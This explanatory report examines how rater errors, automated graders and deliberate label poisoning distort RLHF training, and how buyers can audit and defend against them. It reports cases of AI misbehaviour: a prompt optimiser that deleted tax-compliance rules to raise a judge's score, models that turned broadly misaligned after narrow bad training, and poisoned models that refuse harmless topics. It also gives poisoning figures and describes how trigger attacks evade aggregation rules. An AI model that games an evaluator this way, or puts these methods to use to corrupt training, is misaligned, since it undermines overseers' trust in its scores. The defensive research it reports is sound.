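In September 2025, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates responses for Google, seemed to be using its raters to train a Google system to rate responses automatically. According to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, which quotes the report, WIRED based this on internal documents, and workers feared they were training their replacements. The Guardian had earlier described Google's raters as working in isolation under increasingly tight deadlines. If hurried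 work produced systematic errors, a grader trained on it could repeat them after the raters had left. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* notes that it was unclear whether the system was ready to replace the raters, and none of these accounts reports how accurate it was.

An automated grader can change the size of an error as well as spread it. This can happen if the grader learns exactly how often the pooled labels favour each kind of response, then always picks the response more likely to be favoured.

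| Case | Human labels favouring B | Grader's verdicts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, all sites careful | 48.0% | 0% |
| Near-tie, one site always chooses B | 53.2% | 100% |
| Clear case, all sites careful | 30.0% | 0% |
| Clear case, one site always chooses B | 37.0% | 0% |
| Medicine, faulty site supplies 60% of labels | 72.0% | 100% |

In the near-tie, a 5.2-percentage-point shift in the human labels becomes a 100-point shift in the grader's verdicts. In the clear case, the verdicts omit both the error and the preference of the 30% of careful raters who favoured B. If the next pool consists of 10% human labels and 90% grader verdicts, 95% of its near-tie labels will favour B, and the score difference will grow from 0.13 to 3.0. The buyer can avoid this jump by recording the grader's probabilities and training on those. B would still lead, but with 53.2% of the labels, as before.

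*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions and kept the versions that an automated judge scored highest. Because one test case had an inverted label, the judge counted the model's correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes. The system then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the instructions, which raised the model's score but made it worse at its job.

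The paper concludes that optimisation does not average out an evaluator's errors. This fits a system that searches for whatever change raises the score, but it is too broad as a general rule, because an error disappears in the clear case above.

### Raters who ask the model

Raters who secretly consult a chatbot create a feedback loop if the chatbot is an earlier version of the model being trained. The earlier version's preferences are recorded as human judgements, and the next version is trained on them.

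Whether the loop increases or reduces flattery depends on how often the model already flatters. Suppose a tenth of the raters in the near-tie let the current model choose, and it always picks the kind of response it would write more often. If the model flatters less than half the time, it picks the correction, and the share of labels favouring the correction rises from 52% to 56.8%. If it flatters more than half the time, these raters have the same effect as the always-B site, and the share falls to 46.8%. A company could therefore see no harm from AI-assisted rating for several rounds, until some other error makes the model flatter more than half the time.

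*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version, in which every comparison favoured the latest model. It gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then ran repeated rounds of DPO with the latest model's responses as the chosen ones and the initial model's as the rejected ones. Those two traits grew stronger under most settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the initial model. This matches the first two columns of the earlier table. The effect should be weaker in real loops, because only some raters use a chatbot, but the contractor reports don't include the rate needed to estimate how much weaker.

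### How this differs from model collapse

Some commenters under the Slashdot item brought up model collapse, the gradual loss of accuracy and variety in models trained repeatedly on text that earlier models wrote. Each generation learns from a limited sample of the last one's output, so rare kinds of text tend to disappear. Training on ratings differs from this kind of copying because a person or an automated grader selects which of two responses the next model should imitate.

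Roe and colleagues also tested copying, which rarely strengthened a trait. When they trained models on documents written by earlier models, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Training on example answers gave similarly fragile results. In one case, superstitious optimism grew over successive rounds when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but almost disappeared when it had learned from 26. When copying did strengthen a trait, the text usually became less coherent, and in one case it ended up as rows of lucky emojis.

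Evidence of model collapse therefore doesn't show that training on ratings of generated text will fail. Careful raters add information that the model didn't have, as the gold labels did for Wolf and colleagues. But the finding that copied traits rarely grow doesn't rule out growing errors from biased ratings, because selection can push the model the same way in every round. The two problems could also combine, because raters will face more near-ties if a model's responses become more alike, and a small bias can decide a near-tie.

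### Wrong answers in one subject, bad behaviour in others

In the medicine example, the faulty site's damage stayed within one subject, but experiments on "emergent misalignment" suggest that such damage might spread to others. In these experiments, training a model on a narrow set of bad answers made it behave badly on unrelated questions.

In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, with about 6,000 questions per subject. They then asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obvious ones, and reviewers are less likely to catch them.

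These models learned by imitating full answers. The same team also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. That model also became broadly misaligned, although it received only scores. This is closer to training against a faulty reward model, but the grader was told to reward wrong answers, whereas a faulty site would influence only some of the scores.

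In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, with the harmful answer always marked as better. Before this training, the model had never preferred the harmful answer in a test on eight subjects. After medical training, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the other seven subjects. After financial training, it did so in 97%.

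This damage would have been hard to notice on a standard test. The models' overall score on RewardBench 2, a common benchmark for reward models, fell only about 5 points from 83.8%, and the damaged models still outscored another well-regarded reward model.

The researchers also examined how the reversal happened. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and scores it by how closely the arrow points in a fixed direction. Training shrank the angle between the arrows for sound and harmful answers from 27.6° to 3.5°. It also turned the harmful arrows closer to the scoring direction than the sound ones. A control model that learned only to prefer polite medical answers showed the same shrinkage without the turn. It preferred harmful answers in 9.5% of pairs, but its average margin in favour of sound answers had fallen from 37 points to 3. So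 even accurate labels on one narrow preference can make it easier for a reward model to start preferring harmful answers.

Language models trained on the same pairs were harder to corrupt. None of 800 answers to general questions was misaligned after DPO, compared with 1.2% to 8% after training on the harmful answers as demonstrations. The harm from planted comparisons may therefore depend on whether the company trains a separate reward model.

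| Study | Type of training | Share of bad data | Effect beyond the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and Prakash | Comparisons, reward model | 100% | Prefers harm in 86–97% of pairs in other subjects |
| Puri and Prakash | Comparisons, DPO | 100% | 0 of 800 general answers misaligned |
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Demonstrations | Varied | Broad misalignment, depending on the share |
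| *Conditional misalignment* | Demonstrations | 10%, 20% and 30% | None on standard questions; present in related contexts |

The last row comes from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which trained models on a mix of ordinary recipes and fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient. The models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions at any of the three shares of poisonous recipes. When the questions involved fish or the sea, they gave some misaligned answers, and gave them more often as the share rose. A buyer who suspects bad data in one subject should therefore test questions that only mention that subject, as well as questions about it.

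None of these studies tested a site that supplies 3% of a pool and 60% of one subject, so any estimate of the risk there is a guess. Ordinary human mistakes may also be less dangerous than the model-written answers used in most of these experiments. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained models on human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned at the start.

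The evidence on repair is mixed too. The same team fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a faster recovery, after 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. A team that repairs a model this way should use good examples that resemble the bad ones in length and style, then test the model again after further training.

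### Keeping an independent check on people and graders

Rotating sites between rounds stops one site from pushing the model in the same direction every time. This matters most where one site provides most of the judgments on a subject. The outgoing and incoming sites should both judge several hundred of the same comparisons, so that the buyer can tell whether judgments changed because of the new raters or because of the model's responses. However, new sites waste more data in their first batches, and rotation doesn't help with errors that every site shares.

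The buyer also needs a set of human ratings that is never used to train or adjust a grader. Its raters should work without chatbots and without seeing any grader's verdicts. As with the test labels for a reward model, they should be different people from those who rated the training data. The set needs new responses each round, because a grader that was accurate on an earlier model may misjudge a newer one that writes differently.

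Finally, people should re-rate some of the grader's decisions. When Xu and colleagues had people focus on the labels that their reward model contradicted, language models trained on the resulting data outperformed those trained on full human labels. This method can miss a consistent error in one subject, as described earlier, so the buyer should also have people re-rate a random sample from each subject.

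Suppose the grader always chooses B on medicine, which makes up 5% of its work, and is right everywhere else. If every comparison is like the clear case, careful raters will overturn 30% of correct verdicts and 70% of wrong ones.

| Sample of grader decisions | Expected overturned, sound grader | Expected overturned, faulty on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 400 from the whole pool | 120 | 128 |
| 50 from medicine alone | 15 | 35 |

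Chance alone would typically move the first count by about 9, so the fault would not be visible in the larger sample but would be clear in the smaller one. Near-ties are much harder to audit. Careful raters would overturn 48% of verdicts from a grader that always chose the correction and 52% from one that always chose flattery. Telling these two graders apart takes about 1,200 judgements per subject, so letting the grader record a tie takes less work.

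Each verdict should also be labeled with the grader version that produced it and the sites whose ratings trained that version. Otherwise, a buyer who removes a faulty site's comparisons will leave behind every verdict from graders trained on them.

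## Guarding against deliberate manipulation

An attacker can choose where to put bad labels, whereas careless raters make mistakes wherever they happen to be working. Suppose a pool has 100,000 comparisons, divided equally among 100 subjects, and 500 of the comparisons (0.5%) have bad labels. The table shows the share of labels favouring response A in the worst-affected subject.

| The 500 bad comparisons | Clear case | Near-tie |
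|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 52% |
| Random clicks, spread evenly | 69.9% | 52.0% |
| Always B, spread evenly | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Random clicks, all in one subject | 60% | 51% |
| Always B, all in one subject | 35% | 26% |

Only the last row reverses a preference. Biased raters can cluster in one subject by accident, as in the medicine example, but an attacker can target a subject on purpose.

### Triggers and broad changes

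Some attacks change how the model treats a whole subject, and others change its behaviour only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. If honest raters almost never see the trigger, the attacker supplies nearly all the evidence about prompts that contain it, even if they contribute only 50 of 100,000 comparisons. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model can pass them.

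Researchers began planting triggers in human feedback in 2023. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues planted one through DPO in 2024 by poisoning 0.5% of comparisons, while Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping about 0.3% of labels. Fu and colleagues then built PoisonBench, a benchmark for such attacks. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), PoisonBench's main finding was a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned comparisons and the effect of the attack. Under such a relationship, raising the share from 0.1% to 1% increases the effect as much as raising it from 1% to 10%.

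Not every attacker can plant a trigger. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a rater who can change only the label, not the prompt or the responses. It also shows that sets of flipped labels that differ greatly in size can produce the same reward model, so the number of wrong labels is a poor measure of the harm. Chatbot users who rate replies to their own messages have more control, because they also write the prompts.

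In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons and used DPO to try to make a model criticise AI whenever the topic came up. The model learned the planted preference, but this carried over only partly to the answers it wrote. The researchers suggest that DPO can make one response more likely relative to another without making it likely overall. The result fits Puri and Prakash's finding that models trained with DPO were harder to corrupt than reward models.

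Attacks without a trigger can also work with little planted data if their target is narrow. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on example answers, 2% of them planted. The model refused 68% of prompts on the targeted topics, which were harmless. When they narrowed the target to one aspect of a topic, planting 0.2% was enough to make the model refuse 73% of the time. These percentages may not apply to feedback that compares answers, because the model was trained on example answers instead.

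### Does a bigger pool dilute the attack?

Results from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from documents, suggest that adding clean data may not prevent poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that attacks needed almost the same number of poisoned documents for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A later survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), gives the number as 250.

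That number doesn't transfer directly to human feedback, because a comparison affects a model much less than a document does. But dilution can fail in both cases, because honest data that never mentions a trigger can't counteract the effect of the attacker's data about it. A buyer should therefore consider the number of planted comparisons as well as their share. In a pool of 10,000, 250 planted comparisons are 2.5% of the total, and a random audit might find some of them. In a pool of a million, they are 0.025%, and a random audit of 400 labels would miss all of them about nine times in ten.

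Honest comparisons do dilute an attack on a whole subject, provided they concern that subject.

For some tasks, such as mathematics, a company can avoid preference labels by having a program check the answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker then has no labels to poison, though it notes an exception for training in which untrusted computers generate the responses. Checking answers with a program also can't teach a model tone or judgement.

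In these experiments, the researchers planted the data themselves. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, acknowledges that it assumes an attacker has access to the rater workforce, which no one can verify. The market in rented accounts suggests that access may not be hard to get, but the people in it appeared to want wages rather than influence over a model.

### When sites keep their data

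Some sites can't share their comparisons. A hospital's ratings of medical answers may contain details about patients. In federated averaging, a central server sends the current model to each site, which trains it on its own comparisons and returns the changed parameters, or only the changes (an update). The server averages what the sites send, weighting each site by its share of all the comparisons, so a site with 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons gets a weight of 20%. It then sends out the result for another round. The server never receives the labels, so it can't check raters with gold questions or repeated comparisons unless the sites cooperate.

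*Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) argues that more companies should use distributed post-training, but it also describes a problem that can arise without an attacker. DPO measures each change against a reference copy of the model, so sites with different copies can send conflicting updates. In a small test with five simulated sites, training without a synchronised reference ended with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, roughly the same as random guessing. Renewing the shared reference every four rounds lowered the loss to 0.62, compared with 0.42 for training on pooled data. A server should therefore make sure that all sites use the same reference before treating an unusual update as suspicious.

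Harmful data can also enter by accident. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used federated DPO on a small model with ten participants and about 16,000 prompts, 40% of them with labels that favoured harmful answers. The model's rate of compliance with a standard set of harmful requests rose from 10.8% to 30.8%. The rate was 25.6% when each participant's device filtered out the harmful examples, and 14.0% when it replaced them with examples in which a refusal was the preferred answer. The filter helps honest participants clean their data, but a hostile one could switch it off.

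### Robust averaging on five updates

Robust aggregation replaces the server's average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. In this toy example, five sites of equal size each propose changes to two parameters, and site E is hostile.

| Site | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Squared distances to the two nearest sites | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 + 0.08 | 0.10 |
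| B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.08 + 0.10 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.08 + 0.10 | 0.18 |
| D | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.02 + 0.10 | 0.12 |
| E | −6.0 | 9.0 | 92.48 + 98.00 | 190.48 |

The changes at the honest sites average 1.03 and 2.03. Including site E shifts these averages to −0.38 and 3.42, so one site in five reverses the direction of the first change.

The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately:

1. Sort the five values.
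2. Discard the highest and the lowest.
3. Average the other three.

This gives 0.97 and 2.10, close to the honest average.

Krum looks at whole updates instead:

1. Decide how many hostile sites to allow for, in this case one.
2. Calculate the squared distance between every pair of updates.
3. Score each site by adding its distances to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is the number of sites, minus the hostile ones, minus two. Here that is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2.
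4. Use the update with the lowest score.

Krum chooses A's update, 1.0 and 2.0. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If it averages the four lowest-scoring, it recovers the honest average exactly.

Both rules depend on honest sites outnumbering hostile ones and sending updates similar to one another. They also offer little protection against a harmful update that resembles the honest ones.

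### What happened with real models

Al Mamun and colleagues tested federated training on example answers. With 10% of the participants malicious, the model refused an average of 58.75% of prompts on the targeted harmless topics, without any trigger. It refused fewer than 10% of prompts on other topics, and its helpfulness score barely changed. In a separate test with two malicious participants out of ten, it refused 95% of prompts on one topic. The defense Multi-Krum lowered this only to 92%.

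*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared aggregation rules when three of ten participants were malicious. It also used example answers rather than comparisons. The malicious participants trained on unsafe answers, and the honest ones on real chatbot conversations from one of two datasets. The table shows the safety score, out of 100, that another language model gave the finished 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

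| Participants and rule | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| All honest, plain averaging | 75.8 | 53.9 |
| 30% malicious, plain averaging | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 30% malicious, trimmed mean | 11.4 | 6.0 |
| 30% malicious, Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| 30% malicious, trained detector | 77.1 | 51.4 |

Neither standard rule restored safety, and on WildChat both did worse than plain averaging. One reason may be that the server used only three participants per round. If it draws three at random from ten, three of whom are malicious, malicious participants are the majority in 18% of rounds. A rule that depends on an honest majority can't work in those rounds. A buyer who relies on such a rule should include enough participants in every round to make malicious majorities rare.

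The detector in the last row is a simple classifier trained beforehand on updates from simulated honest and malicious participants. It worked well against attacks like those in its training data, but it might miss new kinds of attack. It also needs retraining for each base model and assumes that participants start from the same random settings. The version in the table requires participants to train an extra copy of the add-on parameters for inspection, so it relies partly on the honesty of the people it is checking.

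Jiang and colleagues argue that distributed training limits damage because a hostile site can influence only its own contribution. Tao and colleagues' results count against this as a general claim. When 20% of participants were malicious and the system used plain averaging, the safety score on LMSYS-Chat fell from 75.8 to 20.8. The model's helpfulness score rose slightly, so a team that tested only for helpfulness would have missed the damage.

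### When an honest community looks like an attacker

Suppose site E in the toy example is an honest clinic whose patients want something different. The trimmed mean and Krum would treat its update exactly as they treated the attacker's. Jiang and colleagues call this the identifiability problem. In their example, a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker spreading medical misinformation can send the same update. Any rule that uses only the updates must treat the two alike, no matter how many updates it collects.

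They suggest two partial remedies, but their experiments didn't test either one against attackers. The first is to recruit a few trusted sites, called anchors, and filter out updates that differ too much from theirs in direction or size. If site A is the anchor, the updates from B, C and D point within about 7° of A's, while E's points 60° away and is nearly five times as long. The server could drop E's update or shrink it to the length of A's. Shrinking it would give an average of 0.57 and 1.99, much closer to the honest average than −0.38 and 3.42, but would leave E some influence whether it is honest or hostile.

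Anchors make the choice of trusted sites very important. If they are all large English-speaking hospitals, honest sites elsewhere may look suspicious. An attacker also gains more by corrupting a trusted source than an ordinary one. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model learned from a trusted set of human comparisons and then labelled data for a larger one. When the researchers poisoned 5% to 20% of the trusted set, the small model increasingly preferred harmful responses and passed this bias on.

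The other remedy is to test each site's preferences on prompts where the safe answer is already known. A server could apply each site's update to a separate copy of the model and check whether that copy still prefers the correction in the antibiotics example. This can catch broad damage, but it will miss manipulation whose target or trigger is outside the test prompts. The clinic might also fail the test if its patients distrust antibiotics.

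These checks conflict with secure aggregation, which protects privacy by using cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. The server therefore can't compare individual sites. A buyer who needs both has to use a more complicated protocol or let a trusted third party inspect the updates.

Jiang and colleagues also propose setting a limit on how far an honest site's preferences may differ from a shared starting assumption, and excluding any site beyond it. The limit makes the buyer's tolerance explicit, but to judge a site's intentions, the buyer needs evidence from outside the training data, such as site visits or interviews with raters. If doubt remains, the buyer can train a separate version of the model for that site's own users.

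### Raters who exaggerate

Someone with a sincere preference can also manipulate the result by exaggerating it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one rater cares only about detail, another cares only about warmth, and the system chooses the response with the highest total satisfaction for the two.

| | Detail | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the first rater claims to hate warmth |
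|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Response B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the system chooses A and each has a satisfaction of 0.50. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent value to them falls to zero and the system chooses B. The first rater's satisfaction rises to 0.75, and the second's falls to zero.

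A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two recent RLHF methods are not strategyproof. One maximises total satisfaction, as in the example, and a single strategic rater can make its result almost arbitrarily bad. The other maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off rater, much like the worst-group training described earlier.

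Full protection against manipulation can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. The researchers prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up achieving only 1/k of the best possible average. Their proof uses a classic result from voting theory, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either let the same voter always decide or always choose between the same two options, and both kinds of rule can serve most raters badly.

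They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. From each rater's comparisons, estimate how much that rater values each quality of a response, such as detail or warmth.
2. Around each estimate, mark the range of values that the data could support.
3. For each quality, take the median across raters, allowing for every value in those ranges.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of the possible medians.

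Taking the median of ratings makes exaggeration useless in simple cases. Suppose five raters value warmth at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the rater at 0.6 claims 5, the mean rises from 0.40 to 1.28, but the median stays at 0.4. If the rater at 0.3 claims 5, the median moves to 0.5, further from what that rater wants.

Because the estimates are uncertain, raters can still gain a little by misreporting. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. If d is the number of qualities, the shortfall from the best model is at most roughly

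√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

with constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour left out. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the mean, and falls as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimating each rater's values separately, and rises with the number of raters unless each supplies more comparisons. To keep it constant when the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many, so the whole pool has to grow eightfold.

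The guarantee assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known qualities and that the model can adjust each quality independently. Real reward models don't work this way, and the paper has no experiment on a language model. The guarantee also covers only a rater acting alone, not a group acting together or one person with 40 accounts. A median can also fail to reflect the views of an honest minority. If six raters rate a quality 0 and four rate it 1, the mean is 0.4 but the median is 0.

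A buyer can still use the main idea by limiting how much any one rater can shift a score, without rebuilding the system around medians.

### Limiting what one site can do

Capping each site's share of the labels on a subject limits the damage without requiring the buyer to identify the attacker. By the earlier threshold, a site that always chooses B and supplies a share s of the labels can't reverse a preference held by more than 1/(2(1 − s)) of careful raters.

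| Cap on one site's share of a subject | Sites needed | Majority that one hostile site can't reverse | Majority that two hostile sites can't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | Above 71.4% | None |
| 20% | 5 | Above 62.5% | Above 83.3% |
| 10% | 10 | Above 55.6% | Above 62.5% |
| 5% | 20 | Above 52.6% | Above 55.6% |

The cap has to apply to each subject and language, not just to the whole pool. It also has to count related sites as one, such as two vendors that hire the same subcontractor. For a rare language, the buyer may not find ten independent sites and would then have to rely on more checking by experts.

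Caps on subjects don't stop a trigger word or phrase, because the attacker can supply all the comparisons that contain it. A buyer with access to the data can search for unusual words or phrases that come mostly from one site and appear in comparisons whose labels nearly all favour the same kind of response.

Access controls make both kinds of attack harder. The people who write prompts shouldn't also judge the responses, and raters shouldn't choose which comparisons they receive. For chatbot ratings, where users both write the prompts and judge the responses, the company can instead use the independent re-rating suggested after the GPT-4o episode. Only a few people should be able to change a submitted label, and the system should keep the original and record who changed it.

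### When the platform itself is the attacker

Checks on sites don't help if the platform handling the labels alters them. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, simulated a training platform that secretly reversed labels on one subject. They trained two small reward models on 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which involved hate speech.

| Share of hate-speech labels reversed | Share of the whole dataset | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
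|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | About 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | About 12% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 100% | About 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Reversing a quarter of the hate-speech labels lowered the reward models' overall accuracy by only one or two points, which a team could easily mistake for chance. Yet when language models were trained against these altered reward models, the clean reward model's scores for their responses had a noticeably different spread. The size and pattern of the change varied between models, all of which had fewer than a billion parameters, and no people judged the responses.

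A buyer who collects labels and sends them to an outside platform for training should keep its own copy. It can compute a cryptographic hash of that copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash the platform reports for its training data. But a dishonest platform could report the right hash and train on different data. A safer check is to train a small reward model elsewhere on the buyer's copy and compare its scores with those of the platform's model on each sensitive subject.

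If the platform also collects the labels, the buyer has no earlier copy to compare them with. The buyer can instead have trusted staff work as ordinary raters, record their own choices privately, and check them against the labels the platform delivers. If the platform reverses a quarter of the labels on a sensitive subject, 20 staff judgements on that subject have a 99.7% chance of including at least one altered label. Twenty judgements spread over the whole dataset would have only a 72% chance. Unlike an unusual preference, a mismatch is direct evidence that someone or something changed the label, though the buyer still has to rule out a software fault.

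## Testing a trained model for one site's errors

The calculations so far predict how far a site's errors will move a model, but they assume two kinds of response and perfect optimisation. To learn how the errors affected a real training run, an auditor has to change the data and retrain the model, or estimate the result of doing so. The table lists four tests, from the one that gives the strongest evidence to the one that needs the fewest resources.

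| Test | Training needed in the illustrations below | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a known error at one site, in several doses | 28 full runs | Does this training process magnify such errors? |
| Retrain without the site | 14 full runs | Did this site's data change the model? |
| Retrain only the reward model without the site | 6 reward-model runs | Did this site's data change the scores? |
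| Estimate each comparison's influence | None, if the reward model exists | Which comparisons deserve a second look? |

A full run means fitting the reward model and then optimising the language model against it.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary by chance. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data, and runs with different seeds produce somewhat different models. The next table shows how many runs give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate, if the rate of flattery has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between seeds.

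| True difference in the rate of flattery | Runs needed on each version of the data |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 |
| 5 points | 7 |
| 2 points | 37 |

The 3 points are an assumption. A buyer can measure the real figure by training several models on the same data and testing them all on the same prompts.

### Planting a known error

1. Choose a site whose labels have passed expert checks, and a behaviour that is easy to measure, such as agreeing with a user's false belief.
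2. Take the site's comparisons between a flattering response and a correction. In a random quarter of them, then half, then all, set the label to favour flattery.
3. Train on each version and on the original data, changing nothing else.
4. Divide the change in the model's behaviour by the change in the labels.

Testing three doses and the original data, with seven seeds each, takes 28 full runs. The formulas from the earlier sections predict these results for the near-tie at β = 10.

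| Share of the site's labels set to flattery | Pooled labels favouring flattery | Model flatters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.0% | 10.1% | – |
| 25% | 49.3% | 15.9% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50.6% | 24.1% | 5.4 |
| 100% | 53.2% | 47.4% | 7.2 |

The gain rises with the dose, so an auditor who tested only the smallest dose would underestimate the harm from a site whose feedback was completely wrong.

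Planting an error is the strongest test because the auditor knows what the error is and chose at random where to put it. The published experiments with flipped labels, described earlier, mostly spread the errors over a whole dataset, so they provide little evidence about a site that dominates one subject. An auditor who cares about that risk should plant the error in that subject.

If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the training process is robust to this error at these doses, to within the width of the interval. The result doesn't cover other errors, such as a hidden trigger, or show whether any real site is at fault. Testing a smaller model would take less compute, but small models can over-optimise sooner than large ones, so the gain may differ.

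### Retraining without the site

To find out what a real site did, the auditor removes its data:

1. Delete the site's comparisons, along with every verdict from an automated grader trained on them.
2. Make a second pool of the same size by deleting as many comparisons at random from the full pool, subject by subject.
3. Train several times on each pool and compare the models.

Without the second step, the auditor could mistake the effect of having less data for the effect of the site. Seven seeds on each pool make 14 full runs. Testing ten equal-sized sites would take 77 runs, even if all ten tests shared the runs on the second pool, so it makes sense to identify suspect sites first with tests that need less compute.

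A change in the model's behaviour shows that the site's feedback affected it, but not that the feedback was wrong, since an honest site with unusual preferences would also change the model.

A negative result is weak evidence that a site is sound, because other sites may share its fault. Suppose three of the ten sites always choose B in the near-tie. The model then flatters 98.5% of the time. Removing any one of the three lowers this only to 92.3%, while removing all three lowers it to 10.1%. An auditor should therefore also remove sites in groups that might share a fault, such as all those that use one subcontractor. If raters at every site consult the same chatbot equally often, removing sites won't reveal any error this causes.

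Later training can also hide an effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that later stages, with other raters, may dilute or override what the model learned in an earlier one. The auditor should measure behaviour after each stage as well as at the end.

### An audit in figures

The figures in this audit are invented. A buyer suspects that one of ten equal-sized sites rewards flattery. The other nine favour the flattering response in 48% of the relevant comparisons, and the suspected site favours it in 78%. The auditor trains five models on each pool and averages the results.

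| Measure | With the site | Without the site | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring flattery | 51.0% | 48.0% | 3.0 points |
| Reward gap, flattery minus correction | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Preference for flattery implied by that gap | 50.5% | 48.5% | 2.0 points |
| Model flatters | 22.4% | 13.0% | 9.4 points |

The third row converts the reward gap into a percentage with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the auditor can compare it with the labels.

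- From labels to reward model, the gain is 2.0/3.0, or 0.67.
- From reward model to behaviour, it is 9.4/2.0, or 4.7.
- Overall, it is 9.4/3.0, or 3.1.

The reward model absorbed only two-thirds of the error, and optimisation then multiplied what was left. Lowering the optimisation pressure or removing the site would therefore help. The error in the model's behaviour is only about a third as large as the error in the site's own labels, which were 30 points off.

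The auditor calculates an interval from the separate runs. With the site's data, the model flattered in 21%, 24%, 19%, 26% and 22% of tests, and without it in 13%, 11%, 15%, 12% and 14%. The variances are 7.3 and 2.5, so the standard error of the difference is √(7.3/5 + 2.5/5), or 1.4 points. With five runs in each group, a 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors on either side of the 9.4-point difference, from 6.2 to 12.6 points. Dividing these limits by the 3-point change in the labels gives a gain between 2.1 and 4.2.

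The whole interval lies above 1, so the auditor can conclude that training magnified this site's error. With only the first two runs on each pool, the interval would have been 0.9 to 6.1, which includes 1 and so would not have supported that conclusion.

This interval covers only the randomness of training. To judge whether a new batch from the same site would have a similar effect, the auditor also has to resample the site's raters at random, with repeats allowed, and train on the comparisons from the resampled set.

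### Retraining only the reward model

Another test takes less compute because it doesn't require training a language model. The auditor fits reward models with and without the site's data and compares their reward gaps on a fixed set of pairs. By the earlier formula for optimisation, the site multiplies the trained model's odds of flattery by e^(β × change in the reward gap), whatever the base model's rate of flattery. In the near-tie case, the always-B site changes the gap by 0.208, so at β = 10 it multiplies the odds of flattery by 8.

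If the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, three runs on each pool are enough to detect that site. A site whose raters click at random changes the gap by only 0.008, so detecting it would take about 600 runs on each pool. For random clicking, the label checks described earlier take far less work.

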